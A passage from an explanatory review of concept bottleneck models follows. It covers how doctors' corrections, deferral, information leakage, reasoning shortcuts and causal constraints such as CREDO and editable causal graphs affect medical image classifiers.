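If $\gamma$ is 1.1, for example, an error that remains after five corrections counts about 1.6 times as much as an error made before any corrections. An earlier method, RandInt, also made corrections during training, but it chose them at random and penalised errors equally regardless of how many corrections the model had received. IntCEM's loss has two further terms. One keeps the concept predictions accurate, and the other trains the policy to imitate Skyline, which is possible because the correct labels are available during training.

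Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that IntCEM clearly outperformed other concept-based models when it received corrections and remained competitive without them. But every correction in its training came from the annotations and was therefore right. Such training doesn't teach the model to discount a doubtful correction, and it may make a doctor's mistaken corrections more harmful.

### Advisers who make mistakes

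If the doctor wrongly changed "several colours" from 0.9 to 0 for the invented mole, the probability of melanoma would drop from 0.48 to 0.13. How often mistakes like this cancel out the benefit of corrections depends on how accurate the model already is. Koh and colleagues' bird models got about 97% of the concepts right, which leaves about four errors in a list of 112. If a birdwatcher who is right 95% of the time overruled the model wherever she disagreed, the list would have five or six errors.

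*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a synthetic benchmark, compares sources of corrections on a task involving robots. One concept bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate without corrections. When a perfect source could correct up to one uncertain concept per robot, accuracy rose to 91.8%. With a less reliable source, labelled "expert", it rose to 88.6%, and with a language model it fell to 83.9%. Allowing more corrections from the "expert" source reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 86.6% with up to three corrections per robot, and to 86.0% when the source could correct every uncertain concept. This is probably because the first correction brought most of the benefit and later ones added mistakes.

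In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) try to predict when a person will do better than the model. They build on *learning to defer*, a method for training a system to pass some cases to a human expert. Their model has an extra possible output, "defer", for each concept and for the final label, and the expert supplies any values the model defers.

A wrong answer from either the model or the expert counts as one error, and each deferral adds a fixed penalty between 0 and 1. The model should therefore defer only when its chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than that penalty. If the model has a 30% chance of misjudging a border and the doctor has a 20% chance, the model should defer at a penalty of 0.05 but not at 0.15. Training a model to minimise this total directly is impractical, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother loss and prove that,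 under certain conditions, minimising it gives the same solution. The training data must include the expert's answers as well as the correct ones, so that the model can learn where the expert tends to go wrong.

The first experiment used artificial data and a simulated expert that was always right. When the penalty for deferring was close to zero, the model deferred every case to the expert. With a penalty of 0.05, it predicted about 30% of the final labels itself, and with a penalty of 0.15, about 83%.

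The second experiment used small pictures of animals and vehicles, with labels that people had already supplied and perfect concept values supplied by a program. The concepts were not detailed enough to tell a deer from a cat, so correcting them could not fix that confusion. When the model could defer the final label as well as the concepts, and deferring carried no penalty, accuracy was 98.4%, and the model still labelled about 82% of the pictures itself. When the penalty was high, accuracy fell to about 83%, the level of an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

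The bird experiment came closest to simulating a fallible adviser. Its expert always knew the species but made mistakes on the concepts, at rates that Pugnana and colleagues based on how uncertain the dataset's annotators had been. Over the whole dataset, deferring concepts to this expert brought no advantage over a model that could defer only the species. It did help with one photograph of a sparrow half hidden by grass, where the model deferred five sensible concepts out of 112, including the bird's underparts, and the expert's answers corrected the model's identification.

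Deferral addresses one weakness in the argument for oversight, because the doctor no longer has to find the suspect values on her own. But the model now determines which values she checks, and if it is confidently wrong about a ragged border, it will not refer the border to her. Pugnana and colleagues also assume a single expert and penalize deferring a concept and deferring a diagnosis equally, though they expect concepts to be easier to supply.

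### Adding concepts to a finished model

Many clinics would start with a classifier that someone else had trained without concepts. A user can still add a concept to it by giving examples, using a *concept activation vector*, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The user collects photographs with and without rulers, and an algorithm finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of points. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary. The further a new photograph lies in that direction, the higher its ruler score. Yan and colleagues obtained the scores for their skin-cancer rules in much the same way.

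Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, used these vectors to turn a finished network into a concept bottleneck. If $f_0(x)$ is the network's list of numbers for a photograph and $v_i$ the vector for concept $i$, the concept's score is

$$
s_i(x) = \frac{f_0(x)\cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^{2}}
$$

A new label predictor then learns to weigh these scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of images per concept, which did not have to come from the network's training data. On one set of skin photographs, eight concepts were almost enough to match the original network. The chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. On a second set it fell from 0.821 to 0.736, a considerable loss that the paper also describes as matching the original.

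To recover lost accuracy, a hybrid version adds a second predictor that works directly from the network's numbers. This brought the score on the second set of skin photographs back to 0.801. The hybrid gives less control, because information about a removed concept can still reach the answer through the second predictor.

A user can also remove a concept from the model by setting its weight to zero, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues had people do this. They set up nine tasks in which one class of pictures changed between training and testing. In one task, every keyboard in the training pictures came with a cat, while the test pictures showed keyboards alone. Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, saw the ten concepts that counted most in favour of the affected class and chose which to remove. The volunteers did not know what had changed in the pictures and learned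 the results only at the end.

| Change to the model | Accuracy, concepts only | Accuracy, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Removing concepts at random | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Removing the concepts people chose | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Removing the most harmful concepts, found with test data | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Further training on the new kind of pictures | 82.4% | 85.6% |

The volunteers removed three to four concepts per task, which took them about 34 seconds. In the concepts-only model, their choices raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points, while random removal lowered it by one or two. Their gains were close to the best found by a step-by-step search using test data, but only about half those from further training, which requires images of the new kind. All 30 volunteers improved their models on average across the nine tasks, though only eight did so in every task.

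This is better evidence about people than any simulated correction, because the volunteers had to use their own judgment. But their task was easy. A cat is clearly not part of a keyboard, while a dermatologist may be less sure which of ten skin patterns a classifier should ignore. The volunteers also had a short list and an instruction to prune it, so they did not have to discover that something was wrong. The figures cover only the class whose pictures had changed, so we cannot tell from them whether the edits harmed performance on the other classes.

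### Concepts without annotators

Preparing even 50 pairs of images per concept takes time, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, which can turn the word "stripes" directly into a concept vector. They took lists of concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers". On a task with 100 kinds of object, accuracy was 52% with concepts learned from labelled images, 60% with the larger set of CLIP concepts, and 70% with the original network. They found CLIP less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

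Much recent work has followed this route. The number of papers in the survey by Knab and colleagues rose from two in 2020 to 50 in 2025, and the newer ones increasingly use language models to propose the concepts and vision-language models such as CLIP to detect them. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images. In some newer methods, when a person corrects one concept, the model also updates related ones.

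The meaning of a correction can still be unclear. Knab and colleagues observe that in many models a concept value of zero may mean weak evidence, definite absence or no information. A doctor who cannot see the edge of a mole because hair covers it may enter 0 for "ragged border", and the model may treat this as evidence of a smooth border.

For a correction to work, the prediction must also depend on the corrected concept. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that some recent models bypass the concept bottleneck entirely and are still less accurate than networks without one. A doctor could correct every concept value in such a model without changing the information its diagnosis depends on.

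## Why a named concept may not mean what its name says

Even when a diagnosis depends on a concept value, correcting that value can make the diagnosis worse. A doctor who reads "ragged border: 0.6" assumes that the number describes the border. Training ensures only that such numbers led to good results on the training photographs, and the number may also carry information unrelated to the border.

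### A border value that contains the diagnosis

Suppose a clinic trains a classifier with a single concept, "ragged border", on 100 photographs in which every melanoma has several colours and every harmless mole has one. Colour is not a listed concept, but the encoder still receives it as part of the picture, and joint training rewards the encoder for including colour information in its output. It can do so by giving single-coloured moles a slightly lower border value.

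| Photographs | True border value | Encoder's border value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 melanomas with ragged borders | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20 harmless moles with ragged borders | 1 | 0.6 |
| 60 harmless moles with smooth borders | 0 | 0.1 |

The label predictor predicts "melanoma" whenever the value is above 0.75, so every diagnosis is right. Every concept is also right if the values are rounded to 0 or 1. Then the doctor looks at a harmless mole with a value of 0.6, sees that its border is ragged, and enters 1, which changes the prediction to "melanoma". If a program made the same kind of correction for all 100 photographs, accuracy would fall from 100% to 80%, because the corrections would erase the colour information the diagnosis relied on.

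The colour information hidden in the border value is an example of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the label when

$$
I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)
$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's value for concept $i$, $C_i$ the true value and $Y$ the label. In the clinic's photographs, the true border value carries about 0.32 bits of information about the diagnosis and the encoder's value about 0.72 bits, which is all there is to know. A value can also leak information about another concept, as the border value here does about colour.

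### Digits that were never there

Leakage is unsurprising under joint training, and Margeloiu and colleagues had already reported it in 2021. It can also occur when the encoder is trained first, without reference to the label, which had looked like a remedy. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concept values were therefore always "no", so a predictor that used them could only guess. A predictor that received the encoder's probabilities instead was right 69% of the time.

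A probability depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it contains some information about the picture's overall shape even when the answer is always no. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" value closely followed the main direction in which the digit pictures varied. That direction alone could distinguish odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

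In a second experiment, the label depended on three independent facts, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A predictor given the true values of those two facts can rank a random positive case above a random negative one at most 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained model reached 99.9%, so its two concept values must have also carried information about the third fact. Adding an unnamed value to hold the missing fact did not help, because that value did not consistently correspond to it. Removing the correlations between concept values did not stop leakage either, since uncorrelated quantities can still reveal a lot about each other.

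Rounding each value to yes or no is a more drastic measure. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model reached high accuracy on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label, and rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%. But many yes-or-no values together can still encode extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless random concepts, rounded in this way, captured more about the digit pictures than one might expect. They suggest comparing how well a model predicts with rounded and unrounded values. If it does much better with unrounded values, its concept list probably needs revising with an expert's help.

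Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez also addressed leakage in a 2022 paper. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they argued that a correction may inadvertently change the hidden information, which makes the correction's effect unpredictable, and that a user who sees only the concept scores cannot reconstruct the model's reasoning. Their design predicts the concepts one after another and has a separate side channel for information the concepts miss.

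### When the photographs change

Side channels and the concept embeddings in IntCEM both help a model stay accurate when the concept list is incomplete, but they also leave information in the model that correcting a concept cannot change. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the pictures differ from those in training, for example because they contain scattered black and white specks. A doctor can often still make out a border in a noisy photograph, so her help should be especially valuable here.

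When a program corrected every concept in a plain concept bottleneck model, the model became as accurate on noisy bird photographs as on clean ones. Each correction replaced a value with a constant, so correcting them all left nothing from the noisy picture. A model with concept embeddings stayed much less accurate on the noisy photographs even after every correction, because it computes its "present" and "absent" embeddings from the picture, and the noise had distorted both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

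Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed list of numbers, $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i$, learned in training, and adds a second list, $r_i(x)$, computed from the picture:

$$
\mathbf{c}_i = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x)
$$

There is one such pair for "present" and another for "absent". $H$ is the uncertainty of the model's probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the probability is 0.5, which removes the picture's own contribution. At a probability of 0.9, about 53% of that contribution remains. The design relies on the observation that models are less certain about concepts in unfamiliar pictures. Training also penalizes errors made using only the fixed lists and true concept values, which prepares the model to work without the leaked information.

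On clean bird photographs with only a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM was right 74.5% of the time, about the same as the older embedding model and far above the plain bottleneck's 56.5%. On noisy pictures, it gained much more from corrections than the other models, by up to about 48% on one set of animal photographs. Before any corrections, though, corrupting 5% of the pixels in the bird photographs lowered MixCEM's accuracy to 29.7% and the older model's to 24.1%.

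All the corrections were simulated, so they were right no matter how poor the picture was. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may fail when a change makes a concept unreadable even to the expert. A model could also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar picture, in which case $H$ would be low and the misleading information would stay.

### A defence of leakage

A year later, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. He pointed out that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts therefore loses accuracy. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts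 almost as well.

The hybrid also responded well to simulated corrections, but only after a change to its training. Without that change, correcting its concepts had almost no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga added a penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, for the errors the model makes when every concept has its true value:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(c, z),\, y\big)\big]
$$

Here $c$ stands for the true concept values, $z$ for the unnamed ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training data. He calls leakage *benign* if two conditions hold. The unnamed part must contain all the information the picture holds about the label beyond the concepts (*sufficiency*), and each concept's contribution must be in the part that a correction changes (*localization*). The border value in the clinic's photographs fails the second condition because it mixes border and colour in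 one number that the doctor overwrites.

He also questions the claim that leaky models are harder to interpret, because its proponents rarely say what would count as evidence against it. To test the claim, he listed the five values that counted most towards each species in the hybrid and in the bottleneck without leakage. The two models' lists shared 4.3 entries on average, about as many as the lists from two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, the hybrid's lists shared only 2.0 entries on average with the bottleneck's.

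This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence about the other 500 values, any of which could respond to a ruler. If one did, the ruler would still affect the diagnosis after the doctor had corrected every concept on her screen. Espinosa Zarlenga regards such shortcuts as a legitimate concern but a general problem of neural networks, and sets them aside. Oversight depends much more on whether the doctor can find the fault and do something about it than on whether the problem is general.

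He replies to a related worry by saying that no model's predictions can be fully explained if its concept list is incomplete, whether or not the model leaks. That seems to confuse explaining the task with explaining the model. A bottleneck with few concepts and rounded values leaves out much of what matters in diagnosing skin cancer, but its answer depends only on the listed concepts, so a doctor can account for all of it, including its mistakes. In the bird experiment, this approach lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, a loss few clinics would accept. Where a hidden cue could do serious harm, it is better to extend the concept list until the loss is acceptable.

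In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, never trained it to predict concepts, and overwrote some of its internal values with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond well to corrections. A model can therefore make good use of a concept value that someone enters without having been trained to report that value accurately, so a successful correction does not prove that the concept values the model reports can be trusted.

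### Corrections that stop halfway

The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ applies to a model whose concepts have all been set to their true values, but doctors will usually correct only one or two. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) showed that this difference matters.

They first prove that a model can meet the two conditions for benign leakage, however strictly they are set, and still become worse by any amount when its concepts are corrected. Suppose an unnamed value signals when the border value is likely to be wrong, and the label predictor reverses the border value whenever the signal is on. When the doctor corrects the border value, the signal stays on, and the predictor reverses a value that is now right. The theorem weakens the earlier paper only somewhat, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already said there that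 no property of the concept values alone could guarantee useful corrections. Whether corrections help also depends on the label predictor.

The experiments used 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts. For each trained model, a program corrected the concepts in 512 random orders, and Verghese and colleagues checked whether the average loss ever rose above its level before any corrections. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly lowered the loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting level at least once. This happened more often when the concept list was less informative about the species.

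Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every single correction that increases the loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big]
$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to be corrected. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. These percentages of orders count any increase in loss, but the increases were small. At the worst point in an order, the loss was on average 0.0054 above its starting level with the first penalty alone and 0.0004 above it with both. Because these losses are averaged over many photographs, corrections could still do large harm on a few, which matters to a doctor who corrects one photograph at a time.

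### Rules that fit the wrong meanings

In a *neuro-symbolic* model, a neural network recognises concepts in the input and a program applies logical or arithmetical rules to them. If a developer supplies the rules but no concept labels, the rules may not settle what the concepts mean, and the model can get the right answers from concepts that have the wrong meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed this fault, called a *reasoning shortcut*, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

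Addition gives the simplest example. A network sees two pictures of digits from 0 to 3 and must read each one. The program adds the two readings, and training tells the model only whether the sum is right. Suppose the training data contain three kinds of pair: 0 and 0, with sum 0; 0 and 3, with sum 3; and 1 and 2, with sum 3. Write $m(d)$ for the reading that the network gives to pictures of the digit $d$. The data then require

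$$
m(0)+m(0)=0, \qquad m(0)+m(3)=3, \qquad m(1)+m(2)=3
$$

The first equation determines how the network reads 0, and the second then determines how it reads 3. The third equation allows more than one reading, even if the network must read each digit differently.

| Picture shows | Intended reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both versions get every training sum right and obey the rule of addition. On a new pair, 1 and 3, the shortcut gives 5 instead of 4. Correcting a reading can also make the answer wrong. Shown a 1 and a 2, the shortcut reads them as 2 and 1 and correctly answers 3. If a user notices the first mistake and changes that reading to 1, the answer becomes 2. It returns to 3 only after she also corrects the second reading.

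The ambiguity disappears when the equations have only one solution. Adding the pair 1 and 1, with sum 2, would ensure this, since twice $m(1)$ must then be 2. So would pairing 1 with a digit whose reading is already fixed, or labelling a few pictures of 1 directly. These fixes all assume that the network reads every picture of a given digit the same way. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the constraints, meaning that swapping two concepts breaks no rule. Medical rules can have such symmetries too. For example, "Refer the patient if the border is ragged or there are several colours" gives the same advice even if the model has swapped the two signs.

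Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss the limits of two remedies: labelling some concepts and training the model to reconstruct its input from them. In the digit example, labelling every 3 would not help, because its reading was never in doubt. Reconstruction would stop the network from giving two digits the same reading, but not from swapping 1 and 2, since it could learn to draw a 1 whenever the reading was 2. Marconato and colleagues conclude that reasoning shortcuts are hard to deal with in general. A developer can at least look for them by having people check a sample of the concept values, since testing the final answers would never reveal these errors.

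### Concept labels from vision-language models

If concepts need labels to fix their meanings, a vision-language model such as CLIP might provide the labels more cheaply than people. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three such models with existing annotations on three sets of images: computer-generated shapes, celebrity faces and birds. Every model used the same list of concepts as the annotators, so only the source of the labels differed.

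The quality of the labels varied greatly. On the birds, Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects described in words, had a precision of 0.97 (the share of reported concepts that were present) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of present concepts that it reported). On the faces, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, gave the best labels, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On the shapes, CLIP scored only about 0.3 on both measures, although the concepts were simple colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial scenes looked too different from the pictures in CLIP's training data.

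They then trained concept bottleneck models on the labels and measured leakage. Their score starts by sorting the concepts from the least to the most closely related to the label. For each number $\ell$ from 1 to the full list of $k$, they trained one simple classifier on the model's values for the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the true values. If the model's values predict the label better than the truth does, they must contain something extra:

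$$
\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(F_{\text{model}}(\ell) - F_{\text{true}}(\ell),\; 0\big)
$$

$F$ measures how well each classifier predicts the label, and $Z$ scales the result so that it can't exceed 1. In the following table, "label score" and "concept score" show how well the model predicted the labels and the concepts. Higher is better for both.

| Images | Source of concept labels | Label score | Concept score | Leakage |
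|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Annotations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | Annotations | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Annotations | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

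The CLIP rows are for the better known of two CLIP-based designs. On the faces, where the task was to predict whether a celebrity was labelled male or female, both machine-labelled models in the table predicted the label slightly better than the annotated one, although their concepts were much poorer. A developer who checked only the final answers would have preferred the machine-labelled models. Leakage, however, was higher with annotations than with machine labels on the birds, and on the faces even the annotated model leaked a lot, particularly through "big lips" and "bald".

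These vision-language models were small and needed little compute, and Debole and colleagues accept that larger ones might label better. Better labels would not remove leakage, because annotated concepts leak as well. A model that recognises a concept poorly may also be unable to use a correction to it. The robot benchmark, *Measuring What Matters*, tested one design in which the internal codes for "present" and "absent" were nearly identical for a concept the model could not recognise, so changing one to the other had hardly any effect. Users may notice that concepts are wrong, and Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, report signs that this lowers their trust. Leakage is harder to notice, because the concept on the screen can be right while the number behind it also carries information about the diagnosis.

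## Causal relations as constraints on learning

A model can detect a concept accurately and still be wrong to base a diagnosis on it. For example, a skin-cancer classifier may detect rulers perfectly but treat them as evidence of melanoma. Several methods let a person correct this kind of mistake by specifying what causes what.

### Correlation and causation

Two things are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 moles. The doctor is worried about 40 of them and lays a ruler beside each of those. Of these 40 moles, 20 turn out to be melanomas, as do three of the other 60. So 50% of the photographs with a ruler show a melanoma, compared with only 5% of those without one.

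Now the clinic tells its staff to put a ruler beside every mole. This is a causal intervention, because the doctor's worry no longer decides where the rulers go. The moles are the same as before, so 23% of the photographs with rulers show cancer. If the clinic had banned rulers instead, 23% of the photographs without them would. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes *do* for an intervention:

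$$
P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{ruler}) = 0.50, \qquad P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{no ruler}) = 0.05
$$

$$
P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{ruler})) = P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{no ruler})) = 0.23
$$

A classifier trained on the old photographs learns the figures in the first line, which help only while the doctor keeps her habit. A car that learns to drive by copying people could make the same mistake and treat the brake light on the dashboard as a reason to brake.

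A causal graph shows which variables each intervention would change. Intervening on a variable removes the arrows from its direct causes, called its *parents*, and keeps the arrows that lead out of it. In the clinic's graph, no arrow leads out of the ruler, so adding a ruler to the picture does not change the mole.

Data alone often cannot determine the direction of an arrow in a causal graph. If smoking and bronchitis tend to occur together, the counts fit an arrow in either direction. Algorithms for *causal discovery*, which infer a graph from data, therefore often return a line with no arrowhead between two variables. A person may know the direction from background knowledge, such as the fact that bronchitis in middle age does not cause someone to start smoking at 16.

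### A cause in the world and a cause in the model

A ruler in an image can cause a classifier to predict melanoma, even though rulers do not cause the disease. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) uses a single causal graph to show effects on both the true outcome, $Y$, and the network's prediction, $\hat{Y}$. An input with no effect on $Y$ can still affect $\hat{Y}$, because the network can use any input it receives.

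Claims about how a network uses its inputs need different evidence from claims about causes in the world. Anyone who can run the network can change one input and see what happens to the output, as Winkler and colleagues did when they pasted scale bars into photographs. Finding out whether running lowers a person's weight requires a trial or knowledge from outside the data. A *causal prior* is an expert's statement about whether or how one variable affects another in the world, and the training method changes the network to match it. If training succeeds, the network matches the prior, but the expert may still be wrong.

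The two kinds of effect should not always match, either. Melanoma causes a ragged border, and diagnosis works backwards from effects to causes, so a model that could use only causes would have to ignore the border along with the ruler. The border is the better clue because cancer affects borders in every clinic, whereas the presence of a ruler depends on how doctors at one clinic work. Restricting a model to causes makes more sense when the task is to predict an effect, such as body mass index from exercise.

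### Penalising the wrong slope

Kancheti and colleagues introduce their method, CREDO, with the example of body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. An expert expects BMI to fall as people run more miles per week. She may not know the exact equation, but she can give the direction or shape of the effect.

Suppose that many people in the training data took up running because they were overweight. A network might then learn that each extra weekly mile raises BMI by 0.1, while the expert states that it lowers BMI by 0.2. CREDO adds a penalty for the gap to the ordinary training loss:

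$$
\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max\big\{0,\; \lVert \nabla_j f \odot M - \delta G^{j} \rVert_1 - \epsilon \big\}
$$

For person $j$, $\nabla_j f$ lists the slopes of the network's output with respect to each input, and $\delta G^j$ lists the slopes the expert stated. $M$ contains a 1 for each input she has a view on and a 0 for the rest, so the penalty ignores inputs she said nothing about. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean "add up the absolute differences", and $\epsilon$ is a margin of tolerance. In the running example, the gap is

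$$
|0.1 - (-0.2)| = 0.3
$$

With a margin of 0.05, this person contributes 0.25 to the sum. If training brings the slope down to −0.16, the gap is 0.04, which is within the margin, so this person contributes nothing. Specifying a slope of zero gives a rule much like the one Yan and colleagues used against rulers.

The penalty applies to each person separately, although the paper's theory concerns average effects. If an extra mile lowered BMI by 0.4 in half the population and did nothing in the other half, the average effect would be −0.2, as the expert said. Training would still push the model's estimates for both halves towards −0.2. An expert who supplies an average effect may therefore unintentionally remove real differences between people from the model.

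She also has to say which kind of effect she means. Owning a dog may lower BMI only because owners walk more. If each dog adds three miles a week, and each mile lowers BMI by 0.2, then

$$
\text{total effect of a dog} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{3 \times (-0.2)}_{\text{through walking}} = -0.6
$$

One expert could say that owning a dog lowers BMI and another that it makes no difference, and both would be right if the first meant the total effect and the second the direct effect. CREDO can constrain either effect, but for a total effect the developer must know which variables lie between the input and the outcome and estimate how they respond to the input. Without a causal graph, the developer can constrain only the direct effect, with the other inputs held fixed.

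If the expert knows the shape and direction of an effect but not its size, the program tries a range of slopes and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out data.

Kancheti and colleagues tested CREDO on twelve datasets. In one, a network classified cars by whether their mileage was better than average. With ordinary training, it learned that larger engines improve mileage. With CREDO, it learned that larger engines reduce mileage, as the researchers had specified, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, to 87.3%. The largest loss in the main experiments was on Boston house prices, where accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.3%. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the car data, the CREDO network was 79.7% accurate and the ordinary one 68.4%, but with light noise the ordinary network was slightly more accurate.

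They also trained a network with the constraint that race should have no direct effect on its predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. They then compared how often the network gave a favourable prediction under different values of race, using a ratio in which 1 means equal treatment. The ratio for Native American defendants improved from 0.63 to 0.82, while the ratio for Asian defendants worsened from 0.95 to 0.84. The stated aim was the same for every group, so anyone relying on such a constraint should check each group's results.

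### Editing the network's graph

With CREDO, the expert must know in advance what to say. *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (Russo and Toni, 2022) instead shows her a graph extracted from the network and lets her object to it.

They start from a design called CASTLE, which contains one small network for each variable, including the one it is meant to predict. Each small network predicts its own variable from all the others, and they share their middle layers. The strength of the connection from variable $i$ to variable $k$ comes from the weights that carry $i$ into the network for $k$:

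$$
w_{ik} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{h} \big(\Theta_1^{i,j,k}\big)^2}
$$

Here $\Theta_1^{i,j,k}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ in the first hidden layer, which has $h$ units. The program draws an arrow from $i$ to $k$ if $w_{ik}$ is larger than both $w_{ki}$ and a chosen threshold. If the connection from income to age has strength 0.3 and the connection from age to income 0.2, the graph will show income causing age.

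An expert can see that this is absurd and delete the arrow. The program then sets the corresponding weights to zero, retrains the rest and shows her the new graph. This repeats until she has no more objections. A deleted connection stays deleted, so this constraint is stricter than a penalty. However, the expert can only rule connections out. If she leaves an arrow in the graph, the network may use that connection but doesn't have to, and she cannot specify the size or sign of the effect.

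Russo and Toni report in their abstract that the method improves prediction "up to 2.4x" and makes the input layer up to seven times smaller. The 2.4x figure comes from predicting Californian house prices with only 100 training examples, where the average squared error fell from 7.05 to 2.94. No human knowledge went into that result, because a program chose the graph by trying different thresholds and keeping the one that predicted best. The paper's main table marks the difference as highly significant, but the tests in its appendix give a p-value of 0.123, which is not significant by the usual standard. With 20,000 examples, the constrained network had a higher error, 1.02 against 0.66.

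The second figure comes from census data on adults, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Here Russo and Toni did add human knowledge, using their own common-sense assumptions, such as that nothing in the data can cause a person's age, sex, race or native country. The table gives the results with 20,000 examples. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random high earner above a random low earner.

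| Constraint on the network | Arrows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 0.76 |
| Common-sense assumptions, stated in advance | 116 | 0.77 |
| Automatic threshold | 46 | 0.86 |
| Automatic threshold, then common-sense edits | 30 | 0.86 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the automatic threshold, which also removed 164 of the 180 arrows. The human edits removed 16 more and did not change the score. This is unsurprising, because those arrows led into variables such as age and sex. They fed the parts of the network that predict those variables, and affected the prediction of income only through the shared middle layers. The edited graph makes more sense, but the experiment provides little evidence that the edits changed how the network predicts income.

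In tests with artificial data, where the true graph was known, Russo and Toni supplied a fifth of the true arrows. With few examples, this helped the program recover the rest but did not significantly improve its predictions. On the graphs with the most arrows, fewer than 40% of the recovered arrows were right on average. An expert could therefore have to correct a graph that is mostly wrong, and would need to know enough about every pair of variables to notice the errors.

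### Letting a correction spread

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds directly into the final prediction. If a doctor corrects the value for "smoker", the final prediction may change, but the value for "bronchitis" does not, even though the two are related. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange the concepts in a causal graph, so that correcting one concept also changes the concepts that depend on it.

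Their model reads only the concepts at the top of the graph directly from the input. It calculates every other concept as a weighted sum of its parents:

$$
V_i = \sum_{V_j \in \text{parents of } V_i} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j
$$

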